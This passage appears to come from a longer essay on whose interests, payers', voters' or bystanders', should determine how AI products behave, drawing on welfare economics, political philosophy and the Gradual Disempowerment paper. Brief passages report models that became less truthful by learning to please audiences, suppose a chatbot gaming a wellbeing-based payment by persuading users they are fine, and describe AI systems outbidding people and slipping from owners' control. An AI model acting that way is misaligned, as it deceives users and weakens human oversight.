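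Suppose 10,000 farmers each pay 50 cents a month for advice by phone. If the advice gets worse and 6,000 of them leave, the service loses $3,000 of its $5,000 monthly income and has to respond. Now suppose a donor pays the $5,000 because the service has 10,000 registered farmers. If 6,000 of them stop listening but stay on the list, the service's income doesn't change, and the donor may still read in the annual report that all 10,000 are satisfied.

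The PlayPump, a roundabout that pumped water as children played on it, shows what can go wrong when donors fund something they won't have to use themselves. The idea's charm was enough to persuade American donors, who in 2006 pledged $16.4 million to install it in African villages. Visitors later found many of the pumps broken, and some women said the old hand pumps had been easier to use.

AI tools can fail in ways that are just as hard to see from a distance. The World Bank describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. A nurse would notice this within a day, but a funder who counted how many clinics had the tool would not.

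Charging users a small fee would restore some feedback, but it can exclude the people the program is meant for. When Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered bed nets against malaria to pregnant women in Kenya, raising the price from nothing to 60 cents cut uptake by 60 percentage points. A service that charged such a fee would get no feedback from the people who left because of the price.

Asking people is cheaper and excludes fewer of them. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) describe five AI services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer can ask a question aloud in her own language. The software turns her speech into text, translates it, combines it with information about weather, soil and markets, and reads an answer back to her. In a study of 800 farmers, the services had a net promoter score of about 60, which is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend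 them minus the percentage who wouldn't. That is high, but it doesn't show whether harvests improved. The researchers work for the organizations behind the project, including the Gates Foundation, and farmers may rate a free service more highly out of politeness.

The Rori trial is better evidence because it measured what the students learned. But a trial tests a product as it was at the time, and repeating it after every update would be slow and expensive.

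*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediary that could provide continuous feedback. It would represent a large group of consumers, use AI to assess how much a service had helped each of them by their own standards, and pay the supplier accordingly. An AI assistant that people used constantly would earn little if it left them worse off. With thousands of members, the intermediary could also bargain with a large company on more equal terms than any one customer could.

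On paper, the proposal improves on both subscriptions and ordinary aid. It could reward a company for what users value, even if they couldn't judge the product when they bought it. If a donor supplied the money, a service that failed its users would lose income even though they had never paid. An advance market commitment defines success before the product exists, whereas an intermediary could revise the definition as it learned what people cared about.

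Which people the developer serves still depends on how the intermediary divides its money. Suppose everyone in the example pays their current AI spending into one pool, for a total of $240, and the intermediary offers $3 for each of the 80 living people whom a design helps. A developer would earn $30 by building A, which helps ten people, and $210 by building B, which helps seventy. B now earns more, even though no outside money has been added. But a heavy spender who puts in $20 and directs only $3 of it would do better to leave the pool. A voluntary intermediary would therefore probably have to give more influence to members who pay more, and equal treatment would require a tax or a donor.

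Measurement is the other difficulty, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. They ask how anyone could assess something like meaningful work without letting suppliers manipulate the result, and who should bear the risk when a benefit takes years to appear. El and Zou's experiment is a warning here, since models that learned to please an audience often became less truthful. A chatbot paid according to how well users say their lives are going might learn to persuade them that they are fine. Children would be especially hard to assess, and people not yet born can't report anything. The borrower who receives a misleading loan offer would count only if she belonged to the group the intermediary represents. (Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that works against people's interests, which could protect her even if she were nobody's customer.)

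The table compares the remedies by who pays, whom the developer then has reason to follow, and how far each remedy reaches the four groups.

| Remedy | Who pays, and does it last? | Whom the developer follows | Poor adults | Offline or unable to pay | Children | Not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Phone companies and governments; lasts if people can afford data | Users, especially likely future customers | Yes, if data and devices are cheap | Yes, for people who were offline | Partly, often on a shared phone | No |
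| Mobile money | Providers, from fees; usually lasts | People who pay | Only with money to spare | Yes, with a phone and some cash | Through parents | No |
| Regional prices | The company, from extra sales; lasts while profitable | Subscribers, each with a smaller weight | Mostly people above extreme poverty | No | Through parents | No |
| Small AI | Usually donors or governments; lasts while they pay | The organization that runs the tool | Yes | Yes, often with a basic phone | Yes, through schools | No |
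| Cash | Governments or donors; lasts while they pay | Recipients, but only slightly | Yes, though little goes to AI | Cash can reach them, but they still need access | Through parents | No |
| AI vouchers | Governments or donors; one year in Malta | Recipients, especially those who may later pay | Yes | Only after they get access | Through parents | No |
| Equal computing shares | No agreed funder | People who use the shares, or whoever buys them | Yes, though many would sell | Only if they can sell | Through parents, if included | No |
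| Direct public purchase | Taxpayers or donors; through 2030 in South Korea | Officials or donors | Yes, in the places covered | Only if the product suits them | Yes, if included | Only if the buyer acts for them |
| Advance market commitment | Donors; ends when the promised money runs out | Whoever writes the specification, and the countries that order | Yes | Yes, if the specification requires it | Yes, as with the vaccine | Only if the specification protects them |
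| Payment by measured benefit | Members or donors; untested | The intermediary's measure of benefit | Only if someone funds their share | Only if someone can assess their benefit | Hard to measure | No |

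## Is weighting by payment wrong in principle?

A donor can pay for safeguards that will protect people born in 2060, and a ministry can buy a chatbot for a child in a poor village. In both cases the developer follows the buyer. This suggests an argument that payment would be the wrong basis for AI behavior even in a much richer and better connected world:

1. AI behavior affects people who don't buy AI.
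2. Anyone whom a decision affects has a claim to count in it.
3. A payment-weighted target counts people only by what they spend, or what others spend on them.
4. No transfer or proxy ends the resulting exclusion for everyone.
5. So payment can't be the basis for deciding how AI behaves, though it can still inform the decision.

Under this conclusion, a developer could still make extensive use of sales figures. If customers pay more for faster answers, they probably want faster answers. But the developer couldn't treat a lack of sales as a sign that nobody has anything at stake.

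### Features that concern only the buyer

Much of what people pay for in an AI product affects only them. A programmer may want short explanations and a dark screen, and there is little reason to consult a farmer in Malawi about either.

One could reply that even a dark screen affects other people, because engineers who work on it aren't working on safeguards. By the same reasoning, a baker who makes wedding cakes affects everyone who would have preferred cheaper bread. If every use of time and money affects everybody, then the claim that AI affects people who don't buy it is true but uninteresting.

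The claim is more useful if it covers only direct effects, such as those on the borrower who reads the misleading loan offer and the girl who has to face classmates who have seen the fake picture of her. The payment formula doesn't require a developer to use the same weights for every feature, so the developer could follow paying customers on tone and length and use a different rule for fraud. The argument then covers much less of a model's behavior, but it still covers the worst harms.

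Neglect is harder to classify than harm. A student who can't get a good AI tutor in Amharic is no worse off than if AI had never existed, at least until she competes for a job against people who had such a tutor. Her claim on the developer seems real but weaker than the borrower's.

### Does everyone affected deserve a say?

Political philosophers call the idea behind the second step the all-affected principle. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) define it as the view that a person should have a say in a decision if, and only if, the decision affects her interests. They take its moral basis to be autonomy, meaning that people should be able to direct their own lives and, where a decision has to be collective, should at least help to make it. They don't argue for the principle itself.

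The principle has absurd results when stated so broadly. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Her right to decide overrides the men's stake in the decision. A company might claim a similar right to design its own product, although that right is harder to accept when the product deceives strangers.

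Robert Goodin found a different problem. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. He argued that avoiding this circle would require including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but argues that the principle then can't draw the boundaries of democratic communities, which is what people wanted it for.

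This is more awkward for a town council than for a company with a billion weekly users, which really can affect almost anyone. But a principle that includes everybody doesn't determine how much each person should count.

Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. Suppose a company asks three patients whether it may train a medical model on their records. Each wants to keep her own records private but would like the company to use the other two sets, since more data would make the model slightly better. With equal votes, each patient loses by two to one, and the company uses all three sets. If each patient instead has a stake of 5 in her own records and 1 in each of the other sets, and votes are weighted by stake, she has 5/7 of the vote on her own records, and all three sets stay private.

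When one person chooses between two products, she will roughly pay more for the one that matters more to her. This breaks down between people with different incomes, which weakens the defence of markets that someone might offer, that payment already gives more weight to stronger interests. Angell and Huseby point out that the amount of money at stake need not match the strength of an interest. If a billionaire stands to lose a fortune on one of her many investments, and a few poor people stand to lose a site central to their way of life, the poor people's interest may well be stronger. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would still get more say in total under their rule, because more decisions affect them.

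Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca want to prevent that. They would give everyone the same total amount of voting power, to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. This is close to a market in which everybody has the same income and can spend it only on influence. Angell and Huseby object that equal totals are unfair to people who have more at stake overall. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead adjust votes according to how well off people are.

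These philosophers disagree about most things, but they all think a person with a great deal at stake should count, even if she has no money.

### Whose costs and benefits count?

Governments face the same question when they use cost-benefit analysis, which usually values a policy by adding up what the people it affects would pay for it. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts had given too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their problem cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

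They also listed four ways to give someone standing, which differ in how much she has to do. She can take part in the decision, as a voter does. Analysts can count her preferences, perhaps through a survey. If she can't express any preferences, as with a baby or someone not yet born, they can count her welfare. Or someone she didn't choose can represent her, like the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. People can therefore have a claim to be counted without having a claim to vote. This removes much of the force of Nozick's example, because the woman can consider her suitors' feelings without giving them a vote.

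Economists still argue about whose gains and losses should count. Trumbull's *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* (1990) tried to settle particular cases using the value assumptions on which the method rests. Zerbe's *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?* (1991) replied that the question of standing is no different from that of rights. On that view, an analyst can ignore a thief's pleasure in a stolen car because the thief had no right to the car. *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that most government agencies still offered only vague or permissive guidance on standing.

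The choice of who has standing can decide whether a policy passes. The Mercatus Center's *Why Conservatives and Libertarians Should Think Globally About Environmental Policy* cites an estimate that only 7% to 23% of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide falls within the United States. If a ton does $100 of harm worldwide, $7 to $23 of that harm is domestic. A rule that cuts emissions at $40 a ton is then worth its cost if everyone has standing, but not if only Americans do.

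In November 2023, the White House budget office published guidance telling US agencies to count, in some cases, a regulation's effects on noncitizens living abroad. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that the guidance also suggested weights for different income groups, based on an elasticity of 1.4. With that figure, a dollar of benefit counts 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as much for a person with half the income of another, and about 175 times as much for a person with one-fortieth of it. These weights have the opposite effect to Negishi weights, which cancel out the extra good that a dollar does for a poor person. The office withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version.

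The history shows that people's claim to have their interests counted isn't self-evident, especially for foreigners and future people. But it doesn't justify a developer in following revenue alone, since an analyst who studies a factory counts the effects on its neighbors whether or not they buy what it makes.

Someone can also have standing in an analysis and still have very little effect on its result. If the analyst measures benefits by what people would pay, without adjusting for income, a woman with no money is included in the total, but her benefits are valued at zero.

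### Wants and reasons

People don't spend only on themselves, so weighting by payment can also count the interests of people who don't pay. In the earlier example of 100 people, ten heavy spenders prefer design A, which has more features for customers. Suppose five of them switch to B because they want its safeguards for children and other people who aren't buyers. Spending on A falls to $100 a month, spending on B rises to $140, and the developer builds B. If only four had switched, the two designs would have tied at $120.

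People without money can benefit this way, but their benefit depends on the consciences of five customers. If those customers lose interest, the fifty people who spend nothing can't do anything about it.

In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1993) argued that people value things in different ways, and that a liberal who cares about freedom and autonomy should therefore accept stricter limits on markets than liberal theory had recognized. *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College handout for students, summarizes the norms she thought suitable for market goods. Exchange is impersonal, each side looks after its own interests, and the buyer can keep others from enjoying what she bought. Markets are also "want-regarding," meaning that a seller responds to what a buyer wants and needn't ask why. An unhappy customer is expected to leave rather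 than argue.

Each of these norms is fine for selling umbrellas, and buyers would resent having to give reasons. But leaving reasons unstated matters when five customers switch to B for the sake of other people's children, because the developer sees only $100 a month moving from one product to another. It may conclude that these customers like software that works on basic phones, and drop the safeguards from the next version.

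Reasons also differ from payments in that their strength doesn't depend on who offers them. If a borrower can show that a loan offer misstates the interest rate, her objection is equally strong whether she is rich or poor. A regulator or a court can act on it, but a developer that looks only at revenue has no reason to consider it.

In *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, Qizilbash (2018) defends economists against Anderson. He argues that her case is weaker if welfare means satisfying people's informed preferences, roughly those they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Those preferences can include friendship, autonomy and understanding, so economics needn't reduce everything to what people buy. He adds that the standard case for markets has always come with warnings that markets are inefficient under some conditions and may distribute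 goods unfairly. He thinks Anderson's real target is the "market enthusiast" who wants to use market thinking everywhere.

Qizilbash seems right about welfare economics, but his defense doesn't justify using revenue to measure success. Revenue comes from actual purchases, including those of parents who couldn't have known how a chatbot would talk to their son at midnight. It also leaves out people with no money, however well informed their preferences are.

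Companies also obey laws that protect people who never pay them. This is a good reply to the claim that AI companies answer only to customers. It is a weaker defense of weighting by payment, because anyone who relies on the law to protect the borrower already accepts that something other than payment should determine how the model treats her.

### An auction with equal money

Some philosophers think that markets express respect for people as equals. Otteson (2021), in *Democracy and People over Profit*, argues that the principle of equal moral agency, which many people use to defend democracy, supports a market economy at least as strongly. The argument has some merit, because a billionaire has to accept a street vendor's refusal, whereas a voter on the losing side has to live with the result. But the AI company never made an offer to the borrower or the girl in the fake picture, so they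 had no chance to refuse.

Ronald Dworkin made a more detailed case by imagining castaways on a desert island who divide everything there by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to spend. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes it, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because no castaway would prefer someone else's bundle of goods to her own. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* notes that this is surprising, since people usually blame markets for inequality and Dworkin uses one to define equality.

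Suppose there are two castaways, five coconuts and 15 fish. Ann spends half her shells on each good, while Ben spends three-quarters of his on coconuts.

| Castaway | Shells | Coconuts bought | Fish bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, equal start | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben, equal start | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Ann, unequal start | 100 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Ben, unequal start | 300 | 4.1 | 9 |

With an equal start, a coconut costs 25 shells and a fish costs 5. Each bundle costs 100 shells, so Ann could have bought Ben's and chose not to. Prices also make each of them take account of what the other wants. Coconuts are expensive because both of them want the few there are, so Ben has to give up five fish to get a third coconut. With an unequal start, Ben ends up with more of everything, and Ann would trade places with him.

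The auction follows the same rule in both cases, and only the distribution of shells differs. Dworkin's example therefore seriously challenges the view that weighting people by payment is always wrong, because it suggests that the problem is unequal purchasing power. The forty light spenders who each count for a twentieth of a heavy spender might have no complaint if everyone had started with the same wealth.

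However, this result doesn't apply directly to AI. Every castaway is present and able to bid, but a child born on the island a year later will find that somebody already owns each coconut tree. Coconuts are also private, while one model's behavior affects many people at once. If Ben buys firewood and his smoke drifts into Ann's hut and makes her cough, the price of the wood doesn't reflect the harm to her.

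Dworkin thought that giving the castaways equal shells to bid with wasn't enough. A castaway who can't walk needs more than the others to live equally well, so Dworkin added an imaginary insurance market to work out what she should receive. Critics have objected that the auction works only under highly idealized conditions and so gives no general support to real markets. The auction is probably best treated as an account of what would make bidding fair, and real purchasing power falls far short of that standard.

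### Letting AI agents bargain

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI could solve many of these problems by making bargaining cheap. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and his neighbor could strike a deal that left both better off. In practice it costs too much to find everyone the pollution affects, negotiate with them and enforce the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that everyone have an AI agent to do this.

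In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting a diesel truck use their street, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. In another, 10,000 people in a poor neighborhood learn that a factory plans to increase its emissions, and their agents immediately form a group and name a joint price. This could help bystanders a great deal, because the residents can name a price without being customers of the factory.

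Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because she needs cash, not because pollution is the best use of her air. The outcome also depends on who starts with which rights. Suppose a truck driver would gain $30 by using a family's street. The family would want $100 to put up with the fumes, but can't afford to pay more than $5 to prevent them. The truck will stay off the street only if the family starts with the right to keep it out.

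| Who starts with the right | What would have to happen for a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The family, to clean air | The driver pays at least $100 to gain $30 | No deal, and the truck goes another way |
| The driver, to use the street | The family pays at least $30 but has only $5 | No deal, and the truck drives through |

Bargaining is free in both rows, but the child breathes the fumes in only one. A legal right can therefore protect people who are too poor to pay for protection. If borrowers have a right not to receive misleading offers, the lender needs their consent to send them, and borrowers don't have to pay him to stop. Desperate people may still sell such a right too cheaply, which is a reason to make some rights impossible to sell.

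Krier proposes several remedies for unequal wealth. Agents would give everyone an equal vote on matters where willingness to pay would be the wrong test, such as the character of a neighborhood. Governments or charities could provide basic agents, much as they provide public defenders, and everyone might get an allowance of computing power. A reader objects in a comment on the Cosmos Institute blog that the rich would still have better agents. A basic agent might lose to an expensive one, as an overworked public defender can lose to a large law firm.

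Krier defends bargaining enthusiastically, but he doesn't think it can settle everything. He says starting rights should be decided through democratic politics, and he would have the state forbid catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics instead of letting anyone put a price on them. Payment would therefore operate within limits set by other means. People not yet born depend entirely on those limits, since an agent can't learn the preferences of someone who doesn't exist.

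### Do elections count more people?

Any rule for combining people's interests either leaves some people out or relies on guesses about what they want. Elections, the obvious alternative to payment, exclude children, most foreigners and everyone not yet born. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. He also quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members.

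In the example of 100 people, much depends on who can vote. Suppose the ten heavy spenders live in the developer's country and everyone else lives abroad.

| Who | Share under payment | One vote for each living adult | One vote for each adult in the developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heavy spenders | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% |
| 40 light spenders | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 10 poor adults | 0 | 16.7% | 0 |
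| 20 children | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 people not yet born | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design chosen | A | B | A |

A worldwide vote of adults would include poor adults and give every eligible voter an equal say, but no such vote exists. A national vote can be worse than the market, because people can buy from a foreign company far more easily than they can vote in its country. Someone in India who pays for ChatGPT Go has a little influence over OpenAI as a customer but cannot vote in California.

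Elections have a better record of extending influence to people who lacked it. Baum mentions that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. That is a precarious way to gain a right, but the men didn't have to give up their own votes or pay anything. Under a payment rule, the only way to include someone is to give her money or spend it on her behalf, and that expense recurs every month.

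The voting age and the payment rule also exclude people for different reasons. The age limit has at least some connection with judgment, but a person's bank balance doesn't show how badly a misleading loan would hurt her. Rich and poor children are also equally unable to vote, and both will be able to when they grow up. Under the payment rule, the rich child has a parent whose money counts, while the poor child may have nobody.

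These advantages are a matter of degree, and that exposes a gap in the five-step argument. If every workable rule leaves somebody out, then leaving somebody out can't be enough to disqualify a rule, or it would disqualify elections too. The argument also needs the claim that some other basis would exclude fewer people, exclude them for better reasons, or make the exclusion easier to correct.

One candidate is a target that counts welfare. It could give every person in the example a weight of one-hundredth, including the twenty who aren't born yet, because nobody has to pay, vote or exist to be included. But somebody has to estimate what is good for people who can't be asked, and whoever does this gains a great deal of power. Kevin Baum (not the author quoted above) and Slavkovik argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025) that no method of combining people's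 views is morally neutral, so moving from payments to surveys or votes doesn't remove the ethical choice.

A mixture of rules seems easier to defend than any single rule. Legal rights could protect bystanders from fraud and other direct harms, public decisions could set safeguards for children and future people, and customers' spending could determine most other AI behavior. Payment would then influence AI behavior without being its basis. This falls short of what the five steps are supposed to deliver, because buyers would still control a large part of the product.

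### When workers stop earning

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who have purchasing power now may lose it. Consumers influence the economy because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. By the paper's figures, about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labor, a share that had been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, most of the money will stop going to workers unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale.

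The paper describes a milder and a more severe version. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose relative influence. Suppose people do all the spending in a $100 economy. The economy then grows to $1,000, of which people spend $200. They are twice as well off, but their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 20%. Under a payment-weighted target, whoever controls the remaining money gets the other 80% of the weight.

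In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. They would be like the landless people in Coles and Hammond's farming economy, who had only their labor to sell.

An economist might object that machines don't own anything and companies belong to shareholders, so people would still control the 80%. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a small group of owners will end up with power, but they also think AI systems may come to make so many decisions, so quickly, that the owners no longer control them. A nurse with no shares loses her influence either way.

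Past automation is another reason for doubt, because people found other work after machines took over weaving and arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, while AI could do nearly all the mental work that displaced workers might move into. They also recognize that people could keep an income through shares, government payments or a basic income. Their argument is a forecast that depends on how far AI replaces workers and how governments respond.

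If the forecast is even partly right, it changes who has an interest in the question. A programmer with a $20 subscription may see little wrong with a rule that favors her. She might judge it differently if she thought she had a good chance of being a light spender in ten years. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, players who might inherit a resource usually took better care of it.

If customers' incomes fell, their other means of pressure would weaken too. A boycott hurts less when the boycotters make up a smaller share of the market, and a strike fails if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

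Votes may not be a safe substitute. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have long needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need helped push them towards public education and wider political rights. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. It might still hold elections, since laws often outlast the conditions that produced them. But people who want AI behavior to depend on something other than money would have more power to bring that about while companies still need them as customers and governments still need them as workers.
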